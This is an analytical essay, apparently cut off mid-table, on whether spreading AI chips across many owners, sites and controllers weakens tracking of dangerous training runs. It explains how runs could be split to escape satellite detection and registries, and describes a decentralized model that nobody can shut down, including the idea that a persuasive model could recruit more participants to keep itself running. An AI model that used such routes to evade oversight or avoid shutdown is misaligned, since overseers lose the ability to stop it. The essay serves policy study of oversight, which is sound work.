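# Does spreading compute across many owners make dangerous AI training runs harder to track?

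## Why large training runs can be tracked

Compute governance is the use of computing power ("compute") to oversee artificial intelligence. Developers make the most capable AI models by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Unlike software, chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity. A government that knows where the chips are and who is using them has a fair idea of who could be building a very powerful model. Tracking is easier because a handful of companies own most of the chips and keep many of them in very large data centers. Some people want to spread the chips across many owners so that no ruler or company can monopolize AI. How much this would weaken oversight depends on what the oversight relies on.

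A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. The model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model data, usually text split into short pieces called tokens, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. The computation takes place on a cluster, a group of AI chips connected to share the work.

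A dangerous training run is one whose model could cause, or substantially help cause, catastrophic harm. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* quotes the usual examples from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025: models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also counts models that are harmless in themselves but could speed up AI research enough to yield a dangerous successor.

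Dangerous models do harm when they are used, but the case for monitoring training is that a model is far easier to stop before it exists, mainly because of scale. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a few. The parameters of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no inspector could confirm that every copy of a model had been deleted.

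### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

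For the main phase of training a language model (pre-training), a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from the work that each token causes at each parameter. Computing the model's prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as much, so four more. INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, has 10 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6×10^22 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI development.)

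The number of chips a training run needs depends on its total FLOP, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 2×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Real runs stay well below the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s, about a fifth of the peak, one H100 performs about 3.5×10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Dividing a run's total FLOP by this figure gives the number of H100s needed to finish it in 100 days.

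| Training compute | Example | H100s for 100 days | H100s for 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^22 FLOP | INTELLECT-1 | 17 | 6 |
| 10^24 FLOP | a possible lower line | 290 | 96 |
| 10^25 FLOP | line in the EU's AI Act | 2,900 | 960 |
| 10^26 FLOP | line in Executive Order 14110 | 29,000 | 9,600 |

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI assumes that chips at large sites reach 30% of their 8-bit peak, which would cut the 29,000 chips to about 19,500. The last column matters as much as the one before it because a developer can, within limits, use fewer chips by training for longer. With 290 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 27 years.

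The compute total also depends on which stages of training are counted, and there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act adds fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much compute. That reason is weaker now because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training favors the better ones. A formula for pre-training doesn't count the compute this uses. In INTELLECT-2, a later Prime Intellect run of this type, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as the machines updating the model, according to Epoch AI.

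### A proxy for danger

Training compute is only an indirect sign of danger. The two are connected by scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. Models with fewer errors tend to have more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more ways to do harm, but each of these relationships is looser than the one before. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Nobody could have predicted from the error curve alone where that jump would come.

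Training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Some models trained with enormous compute pose little risk, while a small model built for a narrow purpose, in biology for instance, may pose a serious one. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Better methods also keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, and Barnett collects estimates of this algorithmic progress that range from 3 times to 60 times a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, then two years from now training it in 100 days would take about 3,200 H100s at the slow rate and eight at the fast one.

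Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter to pick out models for regulators to examine more closely, while tests of the model itself should determine what precautions it needs. Many false alarms are acceptable in such a filter, but it is a much more serious problem if it misses dangerous runs.

### Four properties of compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is a better point of intervention than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. Spreading chips across many owners and places affects some of these properties much more than others.

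A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, and outsiders can see the power and cooling equipment those chips require. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find data centers in satellite images by looking for cooling units with rows of fans, backup generators along the walls and an electrical substation nearby. They then check local permits, since diesel generators usually require an air-quality permit. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the images for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

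However, Epoch AI says this method may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, draws 1,246 megawatts for computing power equal to 1,475,000 H100s, or about 0.85 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that efficiency, the 29,000 chips for a 10^26 run would need about 25 megawatts, though older chips would need more. So even a run at the highest threshold in the table fits in a single building that an outside observer could overlook. If the same chips were split evenly across ten sites, each site would need about 2.5 megawatts.

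Excludability means that a seller can refuse to sell someone chips and a cloud company can cut off a customer. Spreading chips across more owners doesn't stop sellers from refusing future sales, but cloud companies can no longer cut off people who now own the chips they used to rent.

Compute can still be measured when it is spread across many owners, because a chip's speed does not depend on who owns it, but the total is harder to add up. A hundred owners with 290 chips each could together perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, though each would perform only 10^24. If they can train one model jointly, someone has to see all hundred contributions to know that a large run took place.

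Sastry and colleagues describe a supply chain in which very few companies design advanced AI chips, manufacture them or build the lithography machines that the factories need. This is easy to confuse with concentrated ownership, but even if a million people owned AI chips, every chip could still come from the same few factories. In Barnett's view, this makes new chips considerably easier to track than chips already sold and distributed, and it is a natural starting point for any hardware register.

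### Three places to attach oversight

The most direct way to track a training run is through its developer. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which legal requirements apply to a model or its developer, such as notifying an authority, testing the model for dangerous capabilities and protecting it from theft. Developers can tell in advance whether a run will exceed the threshold, because they choose the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before it starts and can estimate its compute as 6ND. They also know far more about the model than anyone else does. However, the authority then relies on the party with the most reason to conceal the run, and a threshold alone gives it no way to find developers who don't report.

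That gap is the reason for turning to the compute provider, the business that rents out the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares providers to banks and airlines, private firms that already check identities and keep records on a government's behalf. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require providers to verify who their customers are and, in some versions, to report certain uses. Heim and colleagues argue that this requires little extra monitoring. From billing records and basic technical data, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the work has used. It cannot tell what data went into the model unless it has access to the customer's files. Providers can also refuse service to customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a developer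 owns its data center, but the check would not be independent because the company would be reporting on itself.

Regulators can also track the hardware. A chip registry would record who holds each AI chip, where it is, and when its owner sells or scraps it. A register of clusters is less detailed and lists only installations above a certain speed. Executive Order 14110 included a reporting requirement of this type alongside its threshold for models. Barnett describes a much stricter version, in which states would gather all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers and allow new chips only there. Registers work even when developers and customers lie, but a register doesn't record what the chips are computing, so it can show who could carry out a dangerous run but not whether anyone has started one. Each of the three approaches makes up for a weakness in another, and all of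 them are easier when there are few developers, providers and sites.

### How concentrated the chips are

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts express chip totals in H100-equivalents. A chip that performs 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main public source for these totals, warns that the conversion uses rated rather than actual performance and that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

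In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest sites at about 300,000. A newer Epoch AI estimate is that 20.2 million had been sold by the end of 2025. It also estimates that the stock tripled that year, so the stock must be much larger now. The largest sites have since grown even more visibly.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Owner | Main users |
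|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Since August 2024 the record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months, though Epoch AI expects nothing meaningfully bigger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. If that whole site worked as one cluster, at the speed assumed above, it would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two days. (It may well not work as one cluster; a data center often serves several purposes at once.)

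Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total.

The companies that train the leading models are not quite the same as those that own the most chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. That totals 6.1 million, or about 30% of the chips sold by then. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly everything they used, so a register of owners would have listed very few chips under either name.

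The figures support the claim that a regulator could cover most of the world's AI compute by dealing with a few companies, but the remainder is still large. The 29% outside the five big owners came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for about 200 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting 100 days. It belongs to Chinese companies, smaller cloud firms, SpaceXAI and a large miscellaneous group that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* labels "Other". The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips. Barnett argues more generally that enough untracked chips can undo a regime even when the tracked share is high. A tenth of one percent of the 2025 stock is about 20,000 chips, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in five months at the speed assumed above.

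## Dispersed ownership, dispersed location and dispersed control

Every AI chip has an owner, a location and someone who decides what it computes. "Spreading compute" can mean spreading any of these. Under dispersed ownership, many people or organizations hold legal title to the chips. Under dispersed location, the chips are at many sites. Under dispersed control, many parties decide separately what their chips run. A company that moves half its chips to a second data center disperses only their location. If it instead sells the chips to a group of investors and rents them back, it disperses ownership but leaves location and control unchanged.

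A similar sale has taken place at the Colossus complex near Memphis, which has belonged to SpaceX since it bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. The investment firm Apollo (2026) announced that it had led the financing for a fund to buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, and lease it to xAI. The lease runs for five years, according to the asset manager State Street. The fund's investors receive quarterly payments. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that SpaceX agreed in May to rent about 325,000 chips to Anthropic, and a few weeks later about 110,000 to Google. So outside investors hold title to some of the chips, one company runs the buildings, and three competing developers decide what to compute.

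Control over computing power includes both choosing what it runs and being able to stop it. Anthropic chooses what its rented chips run, but SpaceX can reclaim them with 90 days' notice and could cut the power immediately if a government ordered it to. Some arrangements involve more companies, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers.

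*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal ownership and jurisdiction) from operational sovereignty (the ability to see and direct what the systems do). The difference can be hard to see in sales figures. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what the company calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Yet according to Epoch AI, companies, not states, seem to own most of those chips.

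### Parties and sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, sort training runs by how many parties contribute the compute and how many places it stands in:

| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralized: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| Many parties | "?" | Decentralized: INTELLECT-1 |

In distributed training, one organization coordinates chips at several distant sites, whereas in decentralized training a community contributes the hardware and no central body coordinates it. Both rely on low-communication methods, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Large companies use these methods because they run short of electricity at any single site, while the people behind decentralized projects mostly want open models and a counterweight to those companies.

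Other writers use "decentralized" for both. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from autumn 2024, defines it as one developer training a model across several data centers. The essay then considers ways to divide 10^26 operations, from a handful of campuses to millions of home computers. The number of parts is a poor guide to how hard the run is to oversee. A developer with five campuses knows everything about its own run, whereas perhaps nobody knows as much about a run on a million home computers.

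The question mark stands for a site that houses chips owned by many parties, an arrangement Kryś and colleagues treat as hypothetical. Universities already do this on a small scale. In the University of Colorado's *Blanca Condo Cluster*, researchers buy their own nodes (individual servers), and the university houses, powers and manages them as one cluster of about 230. Owners have priority on their own nodes and can use other people's when these are idle. Berkeley Lab has a similar program: researchers buy nodes with grant money, and the lab adds them to a shared cluster with fast internal connections. These clusters are small by AI companies' standards. Even if every Colorado node held two Nvidia H200 chips, the most expensive configuration on the university's price list, the cluster would have only about 460 H200s.

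The grid does not treat control as a separate dimension. INTELLECT-1 counts as decentralized because many parties contributed chips, but Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Covenant-72B* that only approved participants could join, with at most 14 nodes and 112 H100s at a time. An authority that wanted to stop the run could have gone to its organizer, Prime Intellect, just as it could have gone to OpenAI to stop the training of GPT-4.5.

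### Five ways to spread the same chips

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. How those chips are spread affects how much an authority looking for the run can see and whom it can order to stop.

If one company spread 29,000 chips evenly across twenty data centers, each site would hold only 1,450, and anyone studying satellite images would probably miss all twenty. The company's own records would still show the whole run, and its suppliers would know how many chips it had bought. The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made this case in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They said that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a leading model's training run, even across several sites. They also expected the large construction works needed to lay fiber-optic cables between sites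 to expose a secret project. That point is weaker, because the United States already has vast amounts of unused fiber, as Kryś and colleagues mention, but the short list of owners is enough for the main argument. To stop the run, the authorities would order one company to end it. If the managers refused, the authorities would have to shut down twenty buildings instead of one, and some of them might be abroad.

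All 29,000 chips could instead be in one building, with ownership divided among 10,000 investors. If the investors hold shares in a company, the company owns every chip. If they own the chips directly, as the researchers in Colorado do, each has about three. Either way, the building has one operator, whom the authority can order to stop. A registry that lists only owners might show 10,000 tiny holdings and no large cluster, but adding each chip's address would reveal the cluster. The investors may have very little say over what the chips compute, because they can leave every decision to the tenant.

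If fifty public institutions each owned 580 chips, kept them at their own sites and made their own decisions, ownership, location and control would all be dispersed. The institutions would still be easy to find, because public bodies have published budgets and known addresses. It would be harder to notice that they were working together, because each could perform only about 2×10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

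Stopping them might take fifty orders, some of them from other governments. With a training method that tolerates dropouts, each institution that obeyed would remove only 2% of the computing power. A joint body that allocates computing time would make this much simpler, because an overseer could contact one office even if many institutions owned the machines. Europe has a similar body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools publicly owned supercomputers across member states. Since a 2024 amendment, it has also set up "AI Factories" to offer this capacity for AI training, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

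If a million households each had one H100, 3% of them would have enough chips for the run, provided their home internet connections allowed it. Each chip would draw about 0.85 kilowatts. Kryś and colleagues equate 100 megawatts with the consumption of 80,000 households, or 1.25 kilowatts each, so a chip would increase a typical household's electricity use by about two-thirds. The power company might notice the increase, but it couldn't easily tell the chip from an electric heater. Inspectors cannot visit a million homes, so sales records would be the main source of information, at least until people started selling their chips secondhand.

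If every household runs its own programs on its own chips, there is no large run to stop. If households lend their chips to a project, the authority could order its organizers to stop the run, because they know about it and can stop sending out work.

The nearest precedent is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins on people's own computers. Kryś and colleagues count 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its 2020 peak, while *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives just over two million devices in all. Both put the combined speed at around 10^18 operations per second or slightly more. At the conversion rate Long uses to compare it with Meta's chips, that equals about 1,200 H100s, or 4% of what the run needs. This comparison is loose because protein simulation is a very different workload from training.

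A volunteer network with no coordinator would have no organizers to contact. Kryś and colleagues write that volunteer networks usually retain two forms of central control: a server through which the copies of the model synchronize, and an organization that assigns work and monitors the machines. A fully peer-to-peer network would have neither. Its machines would exchange updates directly, newcomers could join without anyone's approval, and the other participants would check their work. If one machine failed, the rest would reorganize and continue training. As of 2025, no training system was fully peer-to-peer.

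Covenant-72B, a language model that Lidin and colleagues trained over the internet with open participation, came closer the following year. Clark judged in *ImportAI 449* that the model was about what a user would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. Contributors generally needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, but they did not need anyone's approval to join. The run still had some central points. A validator scored the contributors' updates and chose which ones to use in each round, and the updates passed through online storage from a single company, Cloudflare. The run also depended on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together), where three people hold the keys for software upgrades.

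In April 2026, a public dispute broke out over who controls those keys. Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, pulled his company out of the network and accused Jacob Steeves, one of the network's co-founders, of running it behind a show of shared governance, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Steeves denied that he could cut off payments to Dare's projects but did not address the claim that he controlled the upgrades, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). If Dare is right, an authority could have served an order on Steeves.

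An open network is easy to find because it has to recruit strangers, but an authority could know a great deal about a training run on that network and still have no way to stop it. A closed group whose members already know each other would not need to advertise, so it might be hard both to find and to stop.

### When nobody can switch a model off

Stopping a training run does not remove what it has already produced. The Covenant team published intermediate versions of its model along with the final one, so anyone with enough chips could have resumed the run from the latest copy. Openly published models raise the same problem, though Kryś and colleagues argue that authorities still have some control over them, because running one at scale takes specialized chips that are mostly in large clusters. That control weakens too if volunteers can run the model jointly.

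Volunteers can already run large models together, though slowly. In BigScience's *Petals*, each participant loads part of a model and relies on others for the rest. The system supports Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters. It runs the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at up to six tokens a second, which is fast enough for a chatbot.

Long calls the difficulty of shutting down a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of collective training. In a data center, a few people can cut the power. In the networks Long has in mind, the model is split among many participants, with spare copies of each part, and it keeps running as long as enough participants stay online. Stopping it would require nearly everyone to leave at about the same time, and newcomers to stay away. Participants would have a financial reason to stay, because contributors own a share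 of the model and earn money from its use. A persuasive model could also attract more participants.

Long suggests that outsiders could sabotage a dangerous run by joining it repeatedly and submitting bad updates. This works less well the more carefully the network checks contributions, and a network that pays strangers needs careful checks to keep out cheats. Covenant's validator tests whether each update improves the model, and the system scales updates so that no participant can dominate the result. Long writes that if checks are near perfect, the only remaining option may be physical, such as disrupting communications. Submitting bad updates also does nothing once training has finished.

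Even so, Long thinks that collective training would lower the overall risk. Its data and methods would be public, competing companies would have less reason to race, and participants would have to agree on any change to the model. He also wants to make the complete model impossible to extract, so that nobody could strip out its safeguards. That last protection is the most doubtful, because his paper leaves the technical details to later work and Covenant published its model for anyone to download. If it did work, it would also prevent participants from handing the complete model to an authority. Long works for Pluralis Research, a startup that develops such networks, so he has an interest in the answer. Kryś and colleagues, who have no such product, also see benefits in decentralization. Their slides mark the idea of AI that nobody can shut down as speculative.

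### The argument step by step

The case that dispersal weakens tracking runs as follows:

1. Dangerous models need a large amount of training compute.
2. Few parties hold that much compute today, and they are easy to see.
3. Oversight works through those holders.
4. Dispersal multiplies the holders and shrinks each holding.
5. Many small holdings can together carry out one training run.
6. Therefore dispersal makes dangerous runs harder to track.

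People who build decentralized systems see their work in much the same way. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites the properties that make compute governable and describes decentralized training as a direct attack on that bottleneck. But "dispersal" and "holder" change meaning from one premise to the next. The last column of this table shows what happens to each premise when 10,000 people own one large site.

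| Premise | Kind of dispersal it concerns | With 10,000 owners of one large site |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Need for compute | None | Unchanged |
| 2. Few visible holders | Any, since a "holder" may be an owner, an operator or a user | Many owners, but one visible site and operator |
| 3. Oversight through holders | Control for thresholds and customer checks; ownership and location for registries | Unchanged, except for a registry that lists only owners |
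| 4. More and smaller holdings | Any | True of ownership only; the cluster stays whole |
| 5. Joint runs | Location and control | Not needed, since the chips already stand together |

The most sweeping objection applies to Premise 3. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that most monitoring schemes assume training happens in identifiable data centers, and reports the view of a sceptic, Mueller, that AI compute is simply distributed computing. He argues that to govern it as a general capability, a government would need total control over distributed computing, which is unrealistic. This is a serious objection to any plan for supervising a million households, but it has much less force against a company with twenty data centers or a building with 10,000 owners, where the overseer needs the cooperation of one firm.

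Premises 4 and 5 depend on each other. If small holdings could not combine, spreading all the chips thinly would prevent anyone from carrying out a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would make the overseer's job easier. Premise 5 is also only that the holdings can combine, not that they can do so unnoticed.

That reassurance may not last, because premise 1 weakens as methods improve. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, one institution with 580 chips could by itself match what a 10^26 FLOP run achieves today in about three and a half years, and at the fastest rate in less than a year. Each of the fifty institutions would then be a possible developer, and the authority would have to follow fifty separate programs even if no two of them exchanged an update.

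Joint ownership of a large site does not create those fifty developers as long as one management decides what the cluster runs. If the owners each use their own chips, as in Colorado, the operator has many users to watch instead of one, but it still runs the machines and can turn them off.

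## Why spread compute, and over how many owners

An operator who can shut down a dangerous training run can also shut down anyone else's work, and so can a government that gives the operator orders. People who want compute spread widely worry about this power over other people's work. They expect AI to do much of the work that rulers have always needed other people to do. Whoever controlled most of the chips could then do without most people's cooperation, and independent owners would be one of the few remaining checks. Advocates seldom say how many owners are needed, though the number greatly affects oversight.

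### Ruling without other people's help

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on those citizens. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, which gives even people without a vote some influence. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to give them less say. If AI systems came to do most of the work, taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue.

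A similar argument applies to coups. Someone who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, needs soldiers and police who will carry out orders, and those soldiers and police can refuse or stand aside while others overthrow the ruler. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace many of these people and to help governments predict protests and break them up early. A coup might then require only the few people who control the AI systems, instead of thousands of willing participants.

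In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine extend the argument to companies, which pay employees well and treat them decently when they need their skills. Their remedy begins with defenses against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, because a disaster would give governments a reason to centralize. They also want to strengthen democratic institutions and spread AI as widely as possible, through openly published models, data that people and small firms control, training runs over the internet and, eventually, a GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI work) in every home. They take the personal computer as their precedent, arguing that if it had never taken off, computers would have kept concentrating power in large companies and bureaucracies.

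A government could instead leave the chips with a few companies, tax those companies heavily and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if we rely on this, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. Redistribution would solve an economic problem but give the state more leverage over everyone. People who own productive chips would have an income that doesn't come from the state, though the state could still confiscate the chips.

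Even so, Kulveit and colleagues do not propose spreading compute. They suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and improving democratic procedures, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Much of their argument is about people handing decisions to AI systems, which could happen without any small group seizing power. Companies that insist on close human supervision would lose ground to competitors that don't. Spreading the chips over a thousand competing owners would not reduce that competitive pressure and might increase it.

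They also cite Millidge's historical warning that owning capital does not guarantee lasting power when technology changes fast. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Shares of computing power could shift much faster. If the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, an institution that held 1% of it and bought nothing more would hold about 0.1% two years later. Distributing chips once would therefore be only a brief safeguard. Owners would need a steady supply of new chips, which would give the few companies that make them power over everyone.

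All of this assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people in most roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption. If progress stalled while governments still needed officials and soldiers, the older checks would keep working and there would be less reason to spread the chips.

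Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks decentralization is not enough by itself. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Examples include air filtering, open-source vaccines and secure software. He criticizes people who want to decentralize powerful technology but pay too little attention to defense. If attacking is easier than defending, he argues, the world will face a constant risk of catastrophe, or someone will offer protection and stay in charge permanently.

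### What remains concentrated

The most advanced AI is far from dispersed. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars. Universities made many of the early breakthroughs but can hardly get access to the systems built on them. Konwinski attributes this concentration to the incentives of a few organizations and individuals, not to anyone's plan.

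Vance-Law and Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), based on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and the training of the largest models remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and do not depend on matching the leading models.

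If they are right, much of what advocates want would barely affect the tracking of large training runs. A library that runs an open model on a few chips doesn't concern an authority looking for 29,000 of them. Spreading compute conflicts with tracking only when many owners each have enough chips for a dangerous run, or could pool enough for one. But if a ruler's own AI is far better than everyone else's, smaller systems may offer little protection. Drago and Laine say this depends on whether extra intelligence brings growing or shrinking returns, and they know of no general argument either way. More intelligence may win a race to a discovery, but it helps much less when the discovery requires missing information or a physical experiment.

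### Ten, forty, a thousand or a million owners

Chip owners can limit a ruler's power by refusing to let the ruler use their chips. They can also limit it by using the chips themselves, for example to run models for courts, journalists, opposition parties or other countries.

Owners can restrain a ruler by withholding their compute only if the ruler needs it. Soldiers could stop a coup by refusing to take part because the coup needed soldiers. A million households with one H100 each would have held about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and someone who controlled the other 95% could have ignored them. Only a limit on the share of compute that any one party can control would restrain such a ruler. The households would still gain some independence, because they could run their own models without permission.

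The table shows what would happen if the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were split evenly among owners who each work alone. The assumed chip speed is the same as before.

| Owners | H100-equivalents each | Time for one owner to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,020,000 | a day and a half |
| 40 | 505,000 | 6 days |
| 1,000 | 20,200 | 5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | about 390 years |

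A thousand owners would probably be the hardest case for an overseer. Each could carry out a very large run without help, and there would be too many for the overseer to know well. With a million owners, by contrast, about 1,400 would have to cooperate to finish such a run in 100 days.

Ten owners would be easy to watch. The world is already close to that number, since five American companies hold most of the compute, but all five answer to the same government.

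A rough calculation suggests that a political check needs dozens of owners, and that having thousands adds little. Suppose that a ruler needs more than half the chips, that all owners hold equal amounts, and that each owner has a 30% chance of giving in to the ruler, regardless of what the others do. With a single owner, the ruler has a 30% chance of success. With ten owners, the ruler needs six of them, and the chance falls to about 5%. With forty owners, it is 0.2%.

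The 30% is invented, but it matters less than the assumption that owners decide separately. Forty universities that depend on one ministry for their budgets would probably give in together, so they would be little better than one owner. Forty institutions in several countries, with their own money and directors whom no single government can dismiss, would come much closer to meeting that assumption. They might include universities, public laboratories, hospitals, companies and cooperatives.

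A list of forty such institutions would be short, and an authority could visit every site each year. Agreements would also be easier to reach. Barnett thinks an international deal to restrain AI could now be built around the United States and China, and expects this to become harder as more countries develop advanced AI, because more parties would have to agree.

But a few dozen directors are easier to threaten or bribe than an army, and they might care little about the public, which is a reason to want chips in people's homes as well. Drago and Laine acknowledge that powerful GPUs are still very expensive, and that large providers run models cheaply by pooling requests from many users. For now they suggest better tools for people who want to set up their own clusters, and confidential computing, which lets customers run work in someone else's data center with privacy guarantees they can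 check. Confidential computing doesn't stop the provider from ending the service, though.

Equal shares of chips would not guarantee a balance either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin doubted that competitors would stay close if one of them made a sudden leap, such as a discovery as useful as having a hundred times the compute. With forty equal owners, the one that made this discovery would effectively have more than twice the compute of the other 39 combined. It could then find further improvements before anyone else.

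### The unilateralist's curse

Spreading chips over many capable owners also means that many people could each start a dangerous run. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes decisions that any one member of a group can take for everybody. Each member means well and estimates whether the action would do more good than harm. An action that would do more harm than good still goes ahead if one member overestimates its value by enough, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member.

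One of their examples is close to the argument about compute. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge the decision to publish. They are more confident in judging Thomas Austin, who in 1859 had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England and released them in Australia. Many others could have done the same, and only one person had to act for it to happen.

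Let q be the probability that a given owner starts a dangerous run. The probability that this owner refrains is 1 − q. If N owners decide independently, the probability that they all refrain is (1 − q)^N. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

At first, P grows almost in proportion to the number of owners. If q is 0.1%, P is 1% for 10 owners, 4% for 40 and 63% for 1,000. The next table compares this with the calculation about the ruler.

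| Owners | Ruler wins over a majority, if each gives in with 30% probability | At least one dangerous run, if each starts one with 0.1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5% | 1% |
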